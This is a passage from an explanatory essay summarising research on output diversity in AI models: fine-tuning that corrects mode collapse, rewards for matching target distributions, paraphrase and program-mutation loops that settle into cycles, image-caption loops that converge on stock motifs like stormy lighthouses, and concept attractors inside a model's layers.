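Post-training can also widen the range of answers a model gives. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) trained four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. It divided each model's collision probability, the chance that two of its answers to a question match, by that of the people it was imitating. If 70 percent of people agree with a statement and 30 percent disagree, two of them give the same answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. A model that always agrees has a collision probability of 100 percent, so the ratio is 1.7.

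Before the extra training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means they were too uniform. The fourth was close to 1. After about 3,000 example answers, all four were within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make the ratio worse, as it did for the model that had started near 1, which rose to 2.2 on one survey before coming back down.

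Tuned models can also be too varied. On programming tasks, two of the same models wrote more varied programs than people did, and training on human solutions reduced that variety towards the human level. Skobelev and colleagues conclude that whether a tuned model is too uniform or too varied depends on the model and the data. Their ratio measures only variety. If a model agreed with a statement 30 percent of the time and people agreed with it 70 percent of the time, their answers would be equally varied and the model would score a perfect 1.

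Arabi and colleagues tried rewards instead of examples. The usual approach scores each answer separately, which makes little sense for a coin flip, since heads is neither right nor wrong. They had the model answer the same prompt many times and gave each answer a reward of

2 × (target share − share among the other answers).

If heads should come up 10 percent of the time but makes up 30 percent of the other answers, another heads earns a reward of −0.4 and a tails earns 0.4. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, the small model's probability of heads fell from 67.8 to 4.1 percent after this training. That is still about eight times too high, but larger models without the training did no better than the small model had before it was trained this way.

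### Loops that settle into a pattern

In the experiments so far, the models mostly answered each request without seeing their earlier answers, so Elara is an attractor only in the loose sense. Several studies have examined loops that could have attractors in the strict sense, but none of those described here counted how often the end states occur in training data.

Wang and colleagues ran their paraphrasing loops for 15 rounds. One sentence was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. By the seventh round, GPT-4o-mini was calling it a "safeguard to prevent" domination by a majority, then a "protection to stop" it, then a safeguard again. To measure such cycles, the researchers compared each version with the one two rounds earlier:

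τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2)),

where d is the share of the text that changed. The score was 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. A text that had stopped changing altogether would also score 1, so a high τ does not prove there is a cycle. But when Wang and colleagues compared all the rounds with one another, the odd-numbered versions resembled each other, and so did the even-numbered ones.

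The cycles persisted when the researchers switched between models or prompt wordings. They think the cycles arise because paraphrasing is reversible, meaning that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Translating back and forth between two languages produced similar cycles. Their set-up also made settling into a cycle more likely, because the software generated ten candidates each round and kept the most likely one.

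Over successive rounds, each version became easier for the model to predict from the one before. A sentence can be easy to predict because it stays close to the previous version, so this does not by itself show a drift towards common phrasing. The loop also did not replace rare subjects with famous ones, since the sentence about the filibuster stayed on that subject.

Rewriting computer programs gives a similar result. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models change a small program 300 times in a row, with no goal except to make a valid change. In 87 percent of these chains, more than 93 percent of the steps returned to a structure the program had already had. A conventional algorithm that made random changes did not repeat structures this often. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that the models tend towards structures common in their training text, but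 did not test this.

### Pictures that end in lighthouses

Repeatedly converting between pictures and captions can lose the original subject completely. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a text, another describe the picture, and the first draw a new picture from the description. They ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, at seven temperature settings. The pictures ended up among just 12 motifs, however varied the starting texts were. These motifs included palatial interiors and, once again, lighthouses, here in storms.

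This is much closer to what people mean by calling a famous concept an attractor, since many different starting points led to a few stock images. The same thing happened with other pairs of models. Hintze attributes it to the training data, saying in Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* that the common denominator of the images is "what we take pictures of". That is a reasonable guess, and researchers could check it by counting lighthouses in a public set of training images. They would also need to check how well each subject is preserved when an image is captioned and then redrawn from the caption. A lighthouse in a storm is easy to describe in a few words and easy to draw from them, so it might last longer than a subject that is more common but harder to describe.

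The end states were also less permanent than they appeared after 100 rounds. According to Scimex, when the researchers ran loops for up to 1,000 rounds, some stayed on one motif for several hundred rounds and then suddenly switched to another.

### A region for each concept

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, use "attractor" in its strict sense to describe what happens inside a model while it reads a single prompt. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and a question about Mount Doom share few words, but by layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, their vectors are close together, along with those for other questions about *The Lord of the Rings*. The vectors for questions about Harry Potter, Narnia and Star Wars form separate clusters, one for each.

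The researchers compare the layers to a contractive map, a rule that brings any two points closer together each time one applies it. The rule "halve the number and add 1" is a simple case. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, and starting from −6 it gives −2, 0, 1 and 1.5. Both series approach 2, the one number that the rule leaves unchanged. For each concept, Chytas and Singh looked for a rule of the form

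V(next) = M V + t

that, after several repetitions, carries the vectors at the start of the model to roughly where they are at layer 24. M is a table of numbers that shrinks distances, and t is a fixed vector.

The term "attractor" is looser here than in the paraphrasing loop. A model's layers differ, so no single rule repeats, and the researchers fit a separate approximation for each concept. The vectors also start from prompts already about that concept. If anything, the result fits poorly with the idea of one default that draws in everything else, because it describes many regions, each drawing in its own prompts.

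Chytas and Singh averaged the vectors for each fictional world and checked which tokens ranked highest for the average. For Narnia, the top tokens included "Aslan", "Oxford" and "Tolkien". "Tolkien" may appear because the model learned that he was friends at Oxford with C. S. Lewis, who wrote the Narnia books, or because the model drifted towards the more famous fantasy writer. The study did not compare common concepts with rare ones.
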